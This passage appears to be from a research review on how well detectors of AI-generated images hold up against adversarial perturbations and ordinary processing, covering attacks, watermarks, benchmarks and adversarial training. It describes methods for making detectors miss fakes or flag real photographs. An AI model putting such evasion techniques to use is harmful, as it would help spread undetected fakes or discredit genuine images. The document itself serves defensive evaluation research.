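The diverse input attack survived medium processing much better, with its effect falling only from 0.86 to 0.71. Mavali and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack resizes the image while computing the perturbation, which favours patterns that work at several sizes. De Rosa and colleagues found supporting evidence. Attacks that transform the image while computing the perturbation produced coarser patterns than ordinary PGD, and coarser patterns are more likely to survive processing.

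However, coarseness can't be the whole explanation. In Mavali and colleagues' results, perturbations against CLIP-based detectors survived processing less well than those against convolutional ones, even though they are coarser and we would expect them to survive better. Perturbations from Chen's CLIP detector reduced UnivFD's AUROC to 0.18, but it rose to 0.62 after medium processing. Perturbations from Corvi's convolutional detector reduced the AUROC of Chen's ConvNeXt detector to 0.01, and it stayed below 0.06 after the same processing.

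One possible reason is that Corvi's training includes heavily processed images. A detector trained this way must use patterns that survive processing, so a perturbation aimed at those patterns might survive too. Neither study tested this.

### Comparing the detectors one by one

The averages hide large differences between detectors. This table gives each detector's AUROC over the three sources. The attack columns are for images that were not processed after the attack.

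| Detector | Unaltered | Medium processing | Heavy processing | Ensemble attack | Diverse input attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Chen (CLIP) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Corvi | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

UnivFD is the clearest example of a detector that withstands processing but not adversarial attack. It was the best of the four detectors after both levels of processing and the worst under the ensemble attack. Its average AUROC stayed steady partly by coincidence. Heavy processing lowered the AUROC on the Stable Diffusion images from 0.96 to 0.88 but raised it on Chameleon from 0.79 to 0.85. Mavali and colleagues suspect that shrinking Chameleon's very large pictures made them more like the training images.

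Other results show that Corvi's detector withstood the ensemble attack only because the surrogates were a poor match for it. The diverse input attack used the same three surrogates and reduced the detector's score to 0.06. The detector also failed under a direct PGD attack. In RAID, where the surrogates included Wang's closely related network, Eddoubi and colleagues lowered its AUROC by 87%.

Performance at a fixed threshold can be much worse than expected from these AUROCs. UnivFD had an AUROC of 0.79 on unaltered Chameleon images but was right only 57% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.5.

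#### Do the two rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ detectors without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between detector $i$'s positions in the two rankings. After heavy processing, the order from best to worst is UnivFD, Chen (CLIP), Corvi, Chen (ConvNeXt). Under the ensemble attack it is Corvi, Chen (ConvNeXt), Chen (CLIP), UnivFD. The differences in position are 3, 1, 2 and 2, their squares add up to 18, and $\rho$ is −0.8.

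The same calculation for every attack, using the detailed results, gives:

| Attack | Correlation with medium processing | Correlation with heavy processing |
|---|---|---|
| Single surrogate | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Ensemble | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Diverse input | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Universal | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Query | −0.4 | +0.8 |

The values range from −0.8 to +0.8, but they should be mostly positive if sensitivity to processing predicted vulnerability to attack. For the query attack and heavy processing, the study's summary table gives −0.8, while its detailed results give +0.8.

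The correlation between medium processing and the ensemble attack also depends on the choice of images. It is +0.8 on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images alone, where all four detectors started above 0.95, and −0.4 over all three sources.

Such swings are normal with so few detectors. Four detectors can be ranked in 24 ways. If every order were equally likely, two rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction a third of the time, and they would be identical one time in 24. These correlations are therefore not evidence for or against the predicted link.

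### Perturbations tested on a commercial detector

Mavali and colleagues also tested HIVE, a commercial detector whose design is secret. They computed perturbations on all four academic detectors with the diverse input attack, then submitted 200 images through HIVE's free web interface. HIVE did far better than the academic detectors on unaltered images and lost much less under attack:

| | Unaltered | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
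|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Real images classified correctly | 99% | 61% | 52% |
| Generated images caught | 96% | 88% | 84% |

Most of the new errors were false alarms. At 8/255, HIVE flagged nearly half of the real photographs but still caught 84% of the generated images. On Chameleon, it caught 92% of the generated images, the same as before the attack. These perturbations would therefore have been more useful for discrediting a real photograph than for hiding a fake. Mavali and colleagues think the perturbations add patterns that resemble those in generated images. They reported the results to HIVE, which confirmed them.

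The test had no random-noise control, so HIVE could have reacted to any unusual noise. Guo and colleagues' results make this less likely. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51 levels, to 100 real and 100 generated images. HIVE flagged none of the noisy real images and missed 23% of the noisy generated ones, so this much stronger random noise caused the opposite kind of error. But the two teams used different images, and HIVE may have changed its detector between the tests.

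### Passive and watermark detectors in the same benchmark

Guo and colleagues' benchmark, ImageDetectBench, covers nine detectors, eight common perturbations and three attacks. The perturbations are two kinds of compression, two kinds of noise, blur, elastic distortion, and changes in brightness and contrast. The benchmark tests the commercial detectors HIVE and Illuminarty only on unaltered images and images with Gaussian noise. It leaves the watermark detector Tree-Ring out of the attacks because Tree-Ring needs too much time and memory. That leaves six detectors for comparing the two kinds of robustness.

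Three of these are passive:

- UnivCLIP is a version of Ojha's detector with a smaller CLIP network.
- FreqDetect applies a simple classifier to an image's frequency components.
- DE-FAKE combines CLIP features of the image with CLIP features of a caption, which a separate model writes if none is available.

The three watermark detectors are StegaStamp, Smoothed StegaStamp and Stable Signature. StegaStamp hides 32 bits in a finished image. Smoothed StegaStamp uses the same network but reads the bits from 100 noisy copies and takes the median number of mismatches. Stable Signature alters the generator so that every image it produces contains the watermark. Guo and colleagues trained the three passive detectors and StegaStamp's network on processed images as well, and Stable Signature's developers had already trained it the same way.

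Watermark and passive detectors differed sharply in their robustness to ordinary processing. After JPEG compression at quality 40, Smoothed StegaStamp classified practically every image correctly, while DE-FAKE, the best passive detector, reached 88%. Under a moderate blur, DE-FAKE scored 81% and UnivCLIP 66%. Stable Signature, the weakest of the three watermark detectors, was 72% accurate at JPEG quality 20, compared with 99% for Smoothed StegaStamp.

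#### Attacks that use only the detector's answers

Two of the three attacks query the target. The Square attack changes random square regions of an image and keeps the changes that move the score in the desired direction. With up to 10,000 queries per image, it made DE-FAKE miss more than 20% of generated images. It rarely made a watermark detector flag an unmarked photograph, and Smoothed StegaStamp also missed few marked images.

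The HopSkipJump attack uses only the detector's verdicts. It starts from an image the detector already misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. Since the attack always ends with a misclassified image, Guo and colleagues measured how much that image differed from the original. DE-FAKE failed on images that looked almost unchanged, whereas fooling Smoothed StegaStamp required visible damage.

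The detectors' robustness ranking under both attacks resembles their ranking under ordinary processing. Smoothed StegaStamp was the most robust detector overall, and DE-FAKE was the most robust passive one. But the HopSkipJump result isn't fully independent evidence, because to hide a generated image, Guo and colleagues started the attack from a JPEG-compressed copy that the detector had missed. If a detector fails under mild compression, the attack starts closer to the original image, which can make it more effective when queries are limited.

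#### White-box attacks

With full access to the detectors, PGD made all six miss every generated image at a budget of 0.01 and flag every real one at 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are only about 2.6 and 1.3 8-bit levels. DE-FAKE failed completely in both directions at 0.003, which is less than one level, so saving the image in an ordinary file might erase the perturbation.

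Smoothed StegaStamp is mathematically guaranteed to give the same verdict after any change below a certain Euclidean length, so the successful attacks must have exceeded that length. With a budget of 0.01 per colour value, a change to a 256-by-256 colour image can have a Euclidean length of up to 4.4.

Fooling the watermark detectors generally took larger perturbations than fooling the passive ones, so the ranking again resembles the ranking under processing. Within the watermark group, however, Stable Signature did much worse than StegaStamp under heavy compression but was about as robust to white-box perturbations that keep a generated image from being detected.

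### The role of detector families

The agreement in ImageDetectBench is weak evidence on whether one kind of robustness predicts the other among passive detectors. Developers design watermarks to survive changes to an image, which could make watermark detectors better at both tests even if the tests are otherwise unrelated.

This effect can be large. Suppose three watermark detectors take the top three places in both rankings and three passive detectors take the bottom three. Suppose also that the order within each group under attack is the exact reverse of the order under processing, so the detector that handles processing best is the easiest in its group to attack. The rank correlation across all six detectors is still +0.54. StegaStamp and Smoothed StegaStamp also share one network, so they don't count as two independent observations.

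In Mavali and colleagues' study, differences between detector families shift the correlation in the opposite direction. The two CLIP-based detectors ranked highest after heavy processing, while the two convolutional detectors ranked highest under the ensemble attack. The ranking after processing fits De Rosa and colleagues' finding that CLIP-based detectors rely more on coarse patterns, which survive processing better.

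The order under the ensemble attack depends more on which surrogates were available. When the target was one CLIP-based detector, the ensemble contained the other, which uses the same CLIP network. The ensemble used against Chen's ConvNeXt detector included Corvi's detector, whose perturbations transfer to it very well. Corvi's detector had no surrogate that effective, since perturbations from Chen's ConvNeXt detector alone lowered the AUROC of Corvi's only from 0.85 to 0.76. The correlation of −0.8 therefore doesn't show that withstanding processing makes a detector easier to attack.

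Comparing detectors within a family avoids some of these problems, but Mavali and colleagues' study allows only two such comparisons, and their results conflict. Corvi's detector did better than Chen's ConvNeXt detector after heavy processing and under all five attacks, which fits the predicted link. UnivFD did better than Chen's CLIP detector after both levels of processing but worse under four of the five attacks.

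*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for a different kind of deliberate change. It tested detectors on photographs in which a generator had filled in part of the scene and the fine detail of the background had then been restored. Corvi's detector had an AUROC of 0.95 after JPEG compression at quality 80 but only 0.52 after this manipulation. A CLIP-based detector scored lower after compression (0.77) but higher after the manipulation (0.67). These results show that a detector can handle compression well and still fail when someone restores the detail it relies on. They don't measure adversarial robustness as defined here, because the manipulation targets a general weakness of detectors and has no limit on pixel changes.

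## When does an ordinary transformation become an attack?

An ordinary transformation becomes an attack when someone chooses it because the detector fails on the result. The same JPEG file could come from a platform that compresses every upload or from a person who tried several quality settings and kept the one that worked. The two cases differ in the amount of search, which can have a large effect. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested an object classifier on slightly rotated and shifted photographs. It recognised 63% of them after one random change each, but only 31% when the researchers tried 775 changes on each photograph and counted it as a failure if the classifier got any of them wrong.

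### Four levels of search

Transformation robustness and adversarial robustness are the two ends of a scale with at least four levels:

1. **One random transformation.** The tester applies a single random change to each image and reports the average accuracy, as most robustness tests do.
2. **The worst of $k$.** The tester applies $k$ transformations to separate copies of an image and counts the detector as wrong if it fails on any copy.
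3. **A search over types and strengths.** The tester works through many combinations systematically, or uses earlier answers to choose the next one.
4. **Free pixel changes.** The tester can change every pixel value separately within a budget, as projected gradient descent does.

Suppose a detector fails on 10% of images under each of ten transformations. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy depends on which images fail:

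| Which images fail | Average accuracy | Images with at most one failure in ten | Worst-of-ten accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10% every time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Independent failures | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| A different 10% every time | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a detector fails on 10% of images under each of ten transformations. If the failures are independent, the detector classifies an image correctly under all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If each transformation instead causes failures on a different 10% of the images, the detector fails on every image exactly once.

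The third column applies an idea from *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which counts an image as handled if the classifier is right under all but a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. With a tolerance of one failure in ten, the detector that fails on a different 10% every time scores highest, although its worst-of-ten accuracy is the lowest. This tolerance suits a threat in which nobody can check the detector's answers, because someone who can check them needs only one failure.

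For random draws, let $p(x)$ be the chance that one random transformation makes the detector wrong about image $x$. If the tester draws $k$ transformations independently for each image, the expected accuracy is

$$A_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p(x))^k\big].$$

With $k = 1$, $A_k$ is the average accuracy. As $k$ grows, it falls towards the share of images for which $p(x)$ is zero. It can't fall below $A_1^k$, so ten random draws would leave at least 35% accuracy in the example. To reach 0%, the tester has to try the whole list without repeats.

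High average accuracy can hide rare failures on every image. If $p(x)$ is 0.1% for every image, accuracy is 99.9% under one random transformation, 99% under the worst of ten, and 37% under the worst of 1,000.

### What search did to image classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues measured several levels of this scale. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size, with a grid that combined 31 angles with 25 shifts. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet).

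| Change to each image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One at random | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Worst of 775 on the grid | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 80% | 63% | 63% |

If every image had been equally likely to fail, the worst-of-ten accuracies would have been 55%, 0.7% and 1%. The measured values are much higher, so failures cluster on the same images. On ImageNet this is partly because the classifier misclassified 24% of the unaltered photographs.

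Two networks can also have similar average accuracy but different worst-case accuracy. A second ImageNet network, trained without random cropping, scored 4 percentage points lower than the first under random changes, but 15 points lower on the grid.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search over angle and shift did no better than a single random change. The classifier's loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search usually gets stuck on one of them. Gradient search works better than random search when the pixels can change freely. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, trying 2,000 random perturbations rarely produced an error on ImageNet pictures for which a gradient attack had succeeded. A tester therefore has to match the search method to the kind of change.

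When a transformation has only a few parameters, trying more of their values eventually stops helping the attacker. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts lowered accuracy only slightly more than a coarser grid did.

The fourth level of the scale doesn't include everything in the third. A small rotation can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a classifier could withstand every perturbation within that budget and still fail when someone tilts the picture. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, a digit classifier trained to resist pixel changes scored 1% on the grid, compared with 26% for the ordinary one. Combining pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so searching both together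 would give the lowest accuracy.

These were object classifiers, but detectors are sensitive to rotation too. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, found that rotation changed the scores of all six detectors they tested, though they measured average shifts and did not search for the worst angle for each image. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Take Fake as Real*, searched for combinations of ordinary processing steps and used them to defeat several published detectors and a commercial one.

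### Random and worst settings in SynthID-Image

Some evaluations report a "worst" result without searching for the worst change to each image. Gowal and colleagues tested eight watermark detectors on 10,000 photographs under 30 transformations. They drew each transformation's strength uniformly from a fixed range in the random setting, and used the most severe strength, usually one end of that range, in the worst setting. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average in the worst setting.

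The table shows, for four of the detectors, the share of watermarked images each one caught. SynthID-O is the version of Google's system that partners can use. The "combinations" apply several operations to the same image.

| Detector | All 30, random | All 30, worst | Combinations, random | Combinations, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 96% | 56% |
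| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 85% | 31% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Detectors differ much less on random combinations of transformations than on severe ones. SynthID-O and WAM, for example, are 4 points apart on random combinations and 42 points apart on severe ones.

The most severe strength isn't always the hardest for a detector. WAM caught 81% of watermarked images after colour changes of random strength and 84% after the most severe ones. Gowal and colleagues warn that neural networks may handle a small rotation worse than a quarter turn. A worst-case test that tries only the extreme strengths can miss such failures.

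The worst setting also averages over transformations, whereas an attacker could pick a different one for each image. The published averages limit how much this would help. SynthID-O missed 0.28% of marked images on average. If all 30 transformations count equally, at most 8.4% of images (30 times 0.28%) can fail under at least one of them. The result for combinations implies that at least 1.9% do. SynthID-O's accuracy when the attacker picks the worst of the 30 for each image is therefore between 91.6% and 98.1%. The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 56% for WAM.

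False alarms can add up in the same way. If the false positive rate averages 0.1% over 30 transformations, up to 3% of unmarked photographs could trigger the detector in at least one transformed version.

The 2026 review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends judging a detector by its accuracy in the weakest relevant environment as well as by its average. The weakest-environment standard is stricter, but it still applies the same conditions to every image. In the ten-transformation example, accuracy in the weakest environment is 90% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a detector that fails on a fixed tenth of images from one that an attacker can always defeat.

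### Degradations that someone might add on purpose

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) notes that images lose quality by accident as they pass through software, and that people may also degrade a fake on purpose to exploit a detector's weaknesses. Both risks motivated the competition, in which entrants had to recognise faces that software had swapped or animated with another person's movements. It included no fully generated images, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the 2026 competition on generated images.

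The organisers made each stage less familiar than the previous one:

| Stage | Images | Degradations | Forgery methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Noise, JPEG compression, smoothing, resizing, colour and contrast changes | 1 |
| Validation | 100 | Also two further kinds of noise | 2 |
| Public test | 1,000 | Also isolated black and white pixels, black-and-white filters, and a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over it | 3 |
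| Private test | 1,000 | Also two more uncommon degradations | 4 |

Half the images at each stage were real. Teams could train on other public datasets, but they had only 24 hours and one submission for the public test. The organisers then ran the seven leading entries on the private test.

There were 337 participants, and 14 teams submitted a final method. Shallow Real won with an AUROC of 0.922 on the public test and 0.917 on the private one. Ant International had the best public score, 0.923, but scored 0.869 on the private test and finished third, behind INTSIG. The lowest public score was 0.600. All seven leading entries scored lower on the private test, by 0.005 to 0.080. That test added new degradations and a new forgery method, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

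The competition measured performance on unfamiliar degradations, which is useful because an attacker has no reason to use familiar ones. But the organisers don't describe any search against the detectors, so in terms of search the competition is at the first level of the scale. An attacker would try several degraded copies of an image and keep one the detector missed, and an AUROC of 0.92 on one version of each image doesn't put an upper limit on how often such a copy exists.

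Including adversarial perturbations in a random mixture doesn't solve this. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) present a dataset with 35 transformations in eleven groups, one of which contains adversarial attacks. For each test image, they draw one to five groups, pick a transformation from each and apply them in random order. If each number of groups is equally likely, about 27% of the images include an attack. A detector that failed on all of these could still classify the other 73% correctly. The dataset has only one processed version of each image, so it can't be used to compute a worst-of-$k$ result either.

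### Intent, visibility or search?

Intent is the most natural way to separate ordinary processing from an attack. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) distinguishes routine degradations from intentional attempts to erase or imitate forensic traces. Intent matters when deciding whether to punish someone, but a detector receives only the pixels, so two identical files must get the same score. Intent affects the measurement only indirectly, because people who want to fool a detector use the transformations that succeed more often than other people do.

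A detector's worst result across many copies can also matter when nobody intends an attack. The viral pictures that Guillaro and colleagues traced had about 60 copies each. If a detector missed each copy of a fake independently with a probability of 10%, it would catch all 60 only 0.2% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but a platform that has to stop every copy still faces conditions closer to the worst case than the average.

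Judged by similarity to the original image, some attacks are more visible than ordinary processing, so visibility doesn't separate the two either. In the measurements described earlier, images were more similar to their originals after an upload to Facebook, X or Telegram than after an adversarial perturbation of 8/255.

Testers still need to consider how visible a change is when deciding which changes to allow. Without a limit, a tester could black out the picture and count the result as a failure of the detector. Gowal and colleagues chose ranges of transformation strength at which human raters still found the image quality reasonable and the content unchanged. Once the allowed changes are fixed, the amount of searching among them determines how close the test comes to the worst case.

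A benchmark should therefore use search to distinguish attacks from ordinary transformations. Testers can control and repeat a search, and state its extent as a number of attempts, without guessing anyone's motives. Counting attempts also puts ordinary tests and attacks on the same scale, since an average is the result for one attempt. But testers must be able to choose the changes themselves. *GlobalForge* (2026) points out that in image sets collected from social platforms, nobody controls the type or strength of the degradation.

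Counting attempts on each image can still underestimate an attack, because someone may have searched for an effective transformation beforehand. Ricker and colleagues trained a CLIP-based detector on compressed real images and uncompressed generated ones, so it learned to associate compression with real images. Compressing generated test images lowered their average score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone who knew about this bias could exploit it on the first attempt.

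Average accuracy may not reveal such a bias. For AIDE, one of the six detectors in *BIAS-ID*, compression shifted scores towards "real", yet on one pair of datasets accuracy and AUROC were higher with compression. Testers can look for the bias by checking whether a single transformation shifts the scores of most generated images in the same direction.

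## Does training against one kind of change protect against the other?

Training against either adversarial attacks or ordinary image processing protects only partly against the other, and detectors seem to benefit less than object classifiers do. Training on random noise made object classifiers somewhat harder to attack, and training on adversarial images helped them recognise noisy and compressed pictures. But detectors trained on compressed and blurred images have failed completely under attack. When Mavali and colleagues rebuilt UnivFD on an adversarially trained version of CLIP, the detector withstood attacks made against other models far better but did slightly worse on processed images.

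Researchers have tried three main treatments:

- Augmentation applies random processing to each training image before the detector learns from it.
- Adversarial training computes a damaging perturbation for each training image and trains the detector on the result.
- Randomised smoothing changes how a finished detector decides. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy and takes the majority verdict.

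For a detector $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, augmentation minimises an average loss over transformations $T$, and adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\, L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{x} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

### Noise training and adversarial training of object classifiers

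If errors under noise and errors close to an image go together, as the half-space formula predicts, training that reduces one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues tested this in 2019 with networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Both noise training and adversarial training increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance from an image to the nearest error an attack could find. Noise training increased noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but increased the distance less.

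They also measured accuracy under 15 other corruptions, averaged over five severity levels. The noise-trained network in this table was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 63% | 91% | 82% |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 90% | 85% |
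| Gaussian blur | 75% | 74% | 82% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Loss of contrast | 92% | 59% | 77% |
| Average of all 15 | 76% | 81% | 81% |

Both treatments helped with JPEG compression, which neither had included in training, but did serious harm under fog and low contrast. Training with stronger noise (standard deviation up to 0.4) made the harm worse and lowered the average to 75%, below the ordinary network's.

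On the larger ImageNet photographs, training with noise of up to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 75.9% to 74.2%, and raised average accuracy under corruptions from 45% to 53%. But while the noise-trained network recognised 57% of images under the most severe Gaussian noise, it recognised only 10% of the benchmark's published copies of the same noisy images, which are JPEGs. Training on one kind of processing at a time may therefore not prepare a network for several in a row.

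The half-space formula shows why noise training gives only moderate protection against attacks. Ford and colleagues calculate that, even for noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error rate must fall below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move an image by up to 13.9. Their noise-trained ImageNet networks still misclassified 40% of images at that noise level.

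### Detectors trained on processed images

Mavali and colleagues attacked four detectors that had all been trained on images with common transformations, and the diverse input attack still lowered their average AUROC to 0.02. The passive detectors in Guo and colleagues' benchmark were also trained on processed images, and all failed under white-box attack. Neither study compared the same detector with and without augmentation, so augmentation may still have made the attacks slightly harder. The closest controlled comparison is Laugros and colleagues' test of object classifiers, in which training on ten ordinary perturbations gave almost no protection against projected gradient descent attacks.

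Augmentation can make a detector robust to compression and still leave it open to attack. For example, suppose a generator makes alternate 8-by-8 blocks of a flat grey area 2 levels lighter and 2 levels darker. This pattern is coarse enough to survive JPEG compression at quality 50 if its blocks line up with JPEG's, because JPEG rounds the average brightness of each block in steps of 2 levels. Augmentation would therefore teach a detector to rely on these blocks and ignore any finer trace. But the pattern is also faint, so an attacker who moves every pixel value against it by slightly more than 1 level can halve its strength and make the detector miss the image.

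### Why adversarial training can fail on detectors

Adversarial training should address this weakness directly, but it often prevents a detector from learning at all. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied three forms of adversarial training to four detector designs on two datasets. The table shows results for the standard form on ProGAN images, with an attack budget of 8/255.

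| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered images, ordinary training | Accuracy on unaltered images, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's network | 99.9% | 50.6% | 49.9% |
| UnivFD | 98.8% | 69.6% | 0% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% | 57.8% | 45.3% |
| NPR | 95.7% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

A detector that calls every image real would score 50% with or without an attack, so 50% under PGD need not mean partial protection, even though the ordinary detectors scored almost 0%. Accuracy under PGD did not exceed 53% in any of the 24 combinations of method, detector and dataset. Two of the methods kept UnivFD's accuracy on unaltered ProGAN images above 95%, but PGD still made it misclassify almost every image. Diao and colleagues likewise concluded that adversarial training can't be directly applied to these detectors.

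The problem seems specific to detection, since the same kind of network did not collapse when Zhang and colleagues trained it adversarially to tell dogs from cats. They explain the difference with mutual information, which measures how much a network's features reveal about the label. On detection data, mutual information stayed near zero throughout adversarial training. This result describes the collapse precisely but doesn't show why the network failed to learn.

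One likely reason is that the training perturbations can be larger than the traces. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels leaves a dog recognizable but can erase or forge a faint trace, as in the checkerboard example. If a detector has only such traces to use, the safest output during training is the same score for every image. Zhang and colleagues observed almost identical scores for real and generated images. Smaller training perturbations might leave traces the detector can learn from, but they would protect only against smaller changes.

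### An adversarially trained version of CLIP

Mavali and colleagues avoided the collapse by using a network that had already been through adversarial training for another purpose. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers retrained so that perturbing an image hardly changes its features. If $\phi_0$ is the original network and $\phi$ the new one, the objective is

$$\min_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

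This training doesn't need images labeled as real or generated. If a perturbation moves the features by at most $\eta$, it can change UnivFD's weighted sum of those features, with weights $w$, by at most $\eta\lVert w\rVert_2$. Mavali and colleagues replaced UnivFD's CLIP with RobustCLIP, trained against perturbations of up to either 2/255 or 4/255, and retrained only the weighted sum.

| Test | Original UnivFD | RobustCLIP, 2/255 | RobustCLIP, 4/255 |
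|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unaltered | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| AUROC, medium processing | 0.895 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| AUROC, heavy processing | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.811 |
| AUROC, diverse input attack | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| AUROC, attack then medium processing | 0.060 | 0.757 | 0.772 |
| TPR at 5% FPR, unaltered | 66% | 62% | 54% |
| TPR at 5% FPR, diverse input attack | 0% | 17% | 30% |

The study's text gives AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.757 for the two defended detectors under the diverse input attack, close to the values in an earlier version of the paper. The table above uses the detailed results instead. The improvement is large with either set of values, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of real images, even the better of the two defended detectors misses 70% of the perturbed fakes.

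The protection did not extend to ordinary processing. On processed images without an attack, both defended detectors scored lower than the original. Heavy processing also reduced their AUROC more (by 0.042 and 0.033) than the original's (by 0.017). However, UnivFD was already unusually stable under processing, so it had little room to improve. A detector that performs much worse on compressed images would be a better test of whether adversarial training helps.

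#### Were the attacks aimed at the defended detector?

Mavali and colleagues write that the defended detectors faced the same attacks as before, and they don't describe computing new perturbations. For the diverse input attack, the surrogates were the other three detectors, none of which used RobustCLIP. The perturbations could therefore have failed because they altered patterns that RobustCLIP ignores, even if other perturbations of the same size would still have fooled the defended detectors.

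Zhang and colleagues' results support this concern. They built UnivFD on RobustCLIP too, but attacked it with full access at 8/255:

| | ProGAN | GenImage |
|---|---|---|
| Original UnivFD, unaltered images | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| With RobustCLIP, unaltered images | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| With RobustCLIP, PGD | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| With RobustCLIP, AutoAttack | 1.9% | 8.2% |

These accuracies are for the 2/255 version. The results for the 4/255 version are almost the same, and its accuracy on unaltered images is identical to two decimal places, which is surprising for two networks trained differently. The defended detector kept about 75% accuracy under a third attack, C&W, but PGD defeated it almost completely, so the 75% is mostly due to C&W failing to find errors that exist.

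RobustCLIP therefore protects against an attacker who prepares perturbations on ordinary detectors, but hardly at all against one with full access at this budget. Its developers have released it, so an attacker could also use it as a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues' budget was two to four times as large as those used to train RobustCLIP, and the defence may work better against smaller perturbations. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images was also much larger in their tests, at 12 to 18 percentage points.

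### When adversarial training helps and when it hurts

Adversarial training has worked better on detectors of manipulated faces. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five such detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of videos with swapped or re-enacted faces. One fifth of the training images carried perturbations of up to 9/255, and the rest were clean. "DUMB" refers to an earlier scheme that classifies attacks by whether attacker and defender share a dataset, model architecture and balance of classes.

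This mixture did not cause the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw. The average AUROC on clean FaceForensics++ images was 0.954 without adversarial training and between 0.943 and 0.955 with it. On Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset with a different face-swapping method, the average rose from 0.798 to as much as 0.829. The perturbations seem to have come from a fixed set computed in advance, so the training resembled augmentation more than the usual adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the detector as it learns. That may be why performance did not collapse.

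Serrano and colleagues then tested the detectors with three attacks: projected gradient descent, the single-step fast gradient sign method, and Diao and colleagues' frequency-based attack. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified. The surrogate had either the same architecture as the target or a different one.

| Perturbations used in training | FaceForensics++, same architecture | FaceForensics++, different architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, same architecture | Celeb-DF-V2, different architecture |
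|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Frequency-based attack | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, from all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training greatly reduced errors on images like those in the training set, and training on perturbations from several architectures gave the best protection against unfamiliar surrogates. On Celeb-DF-V2, however, most adversarially trained versions made more errors than the original detectors. Serrano and colleagues suspect that these versions had overfitted to the perturbations in their training set.

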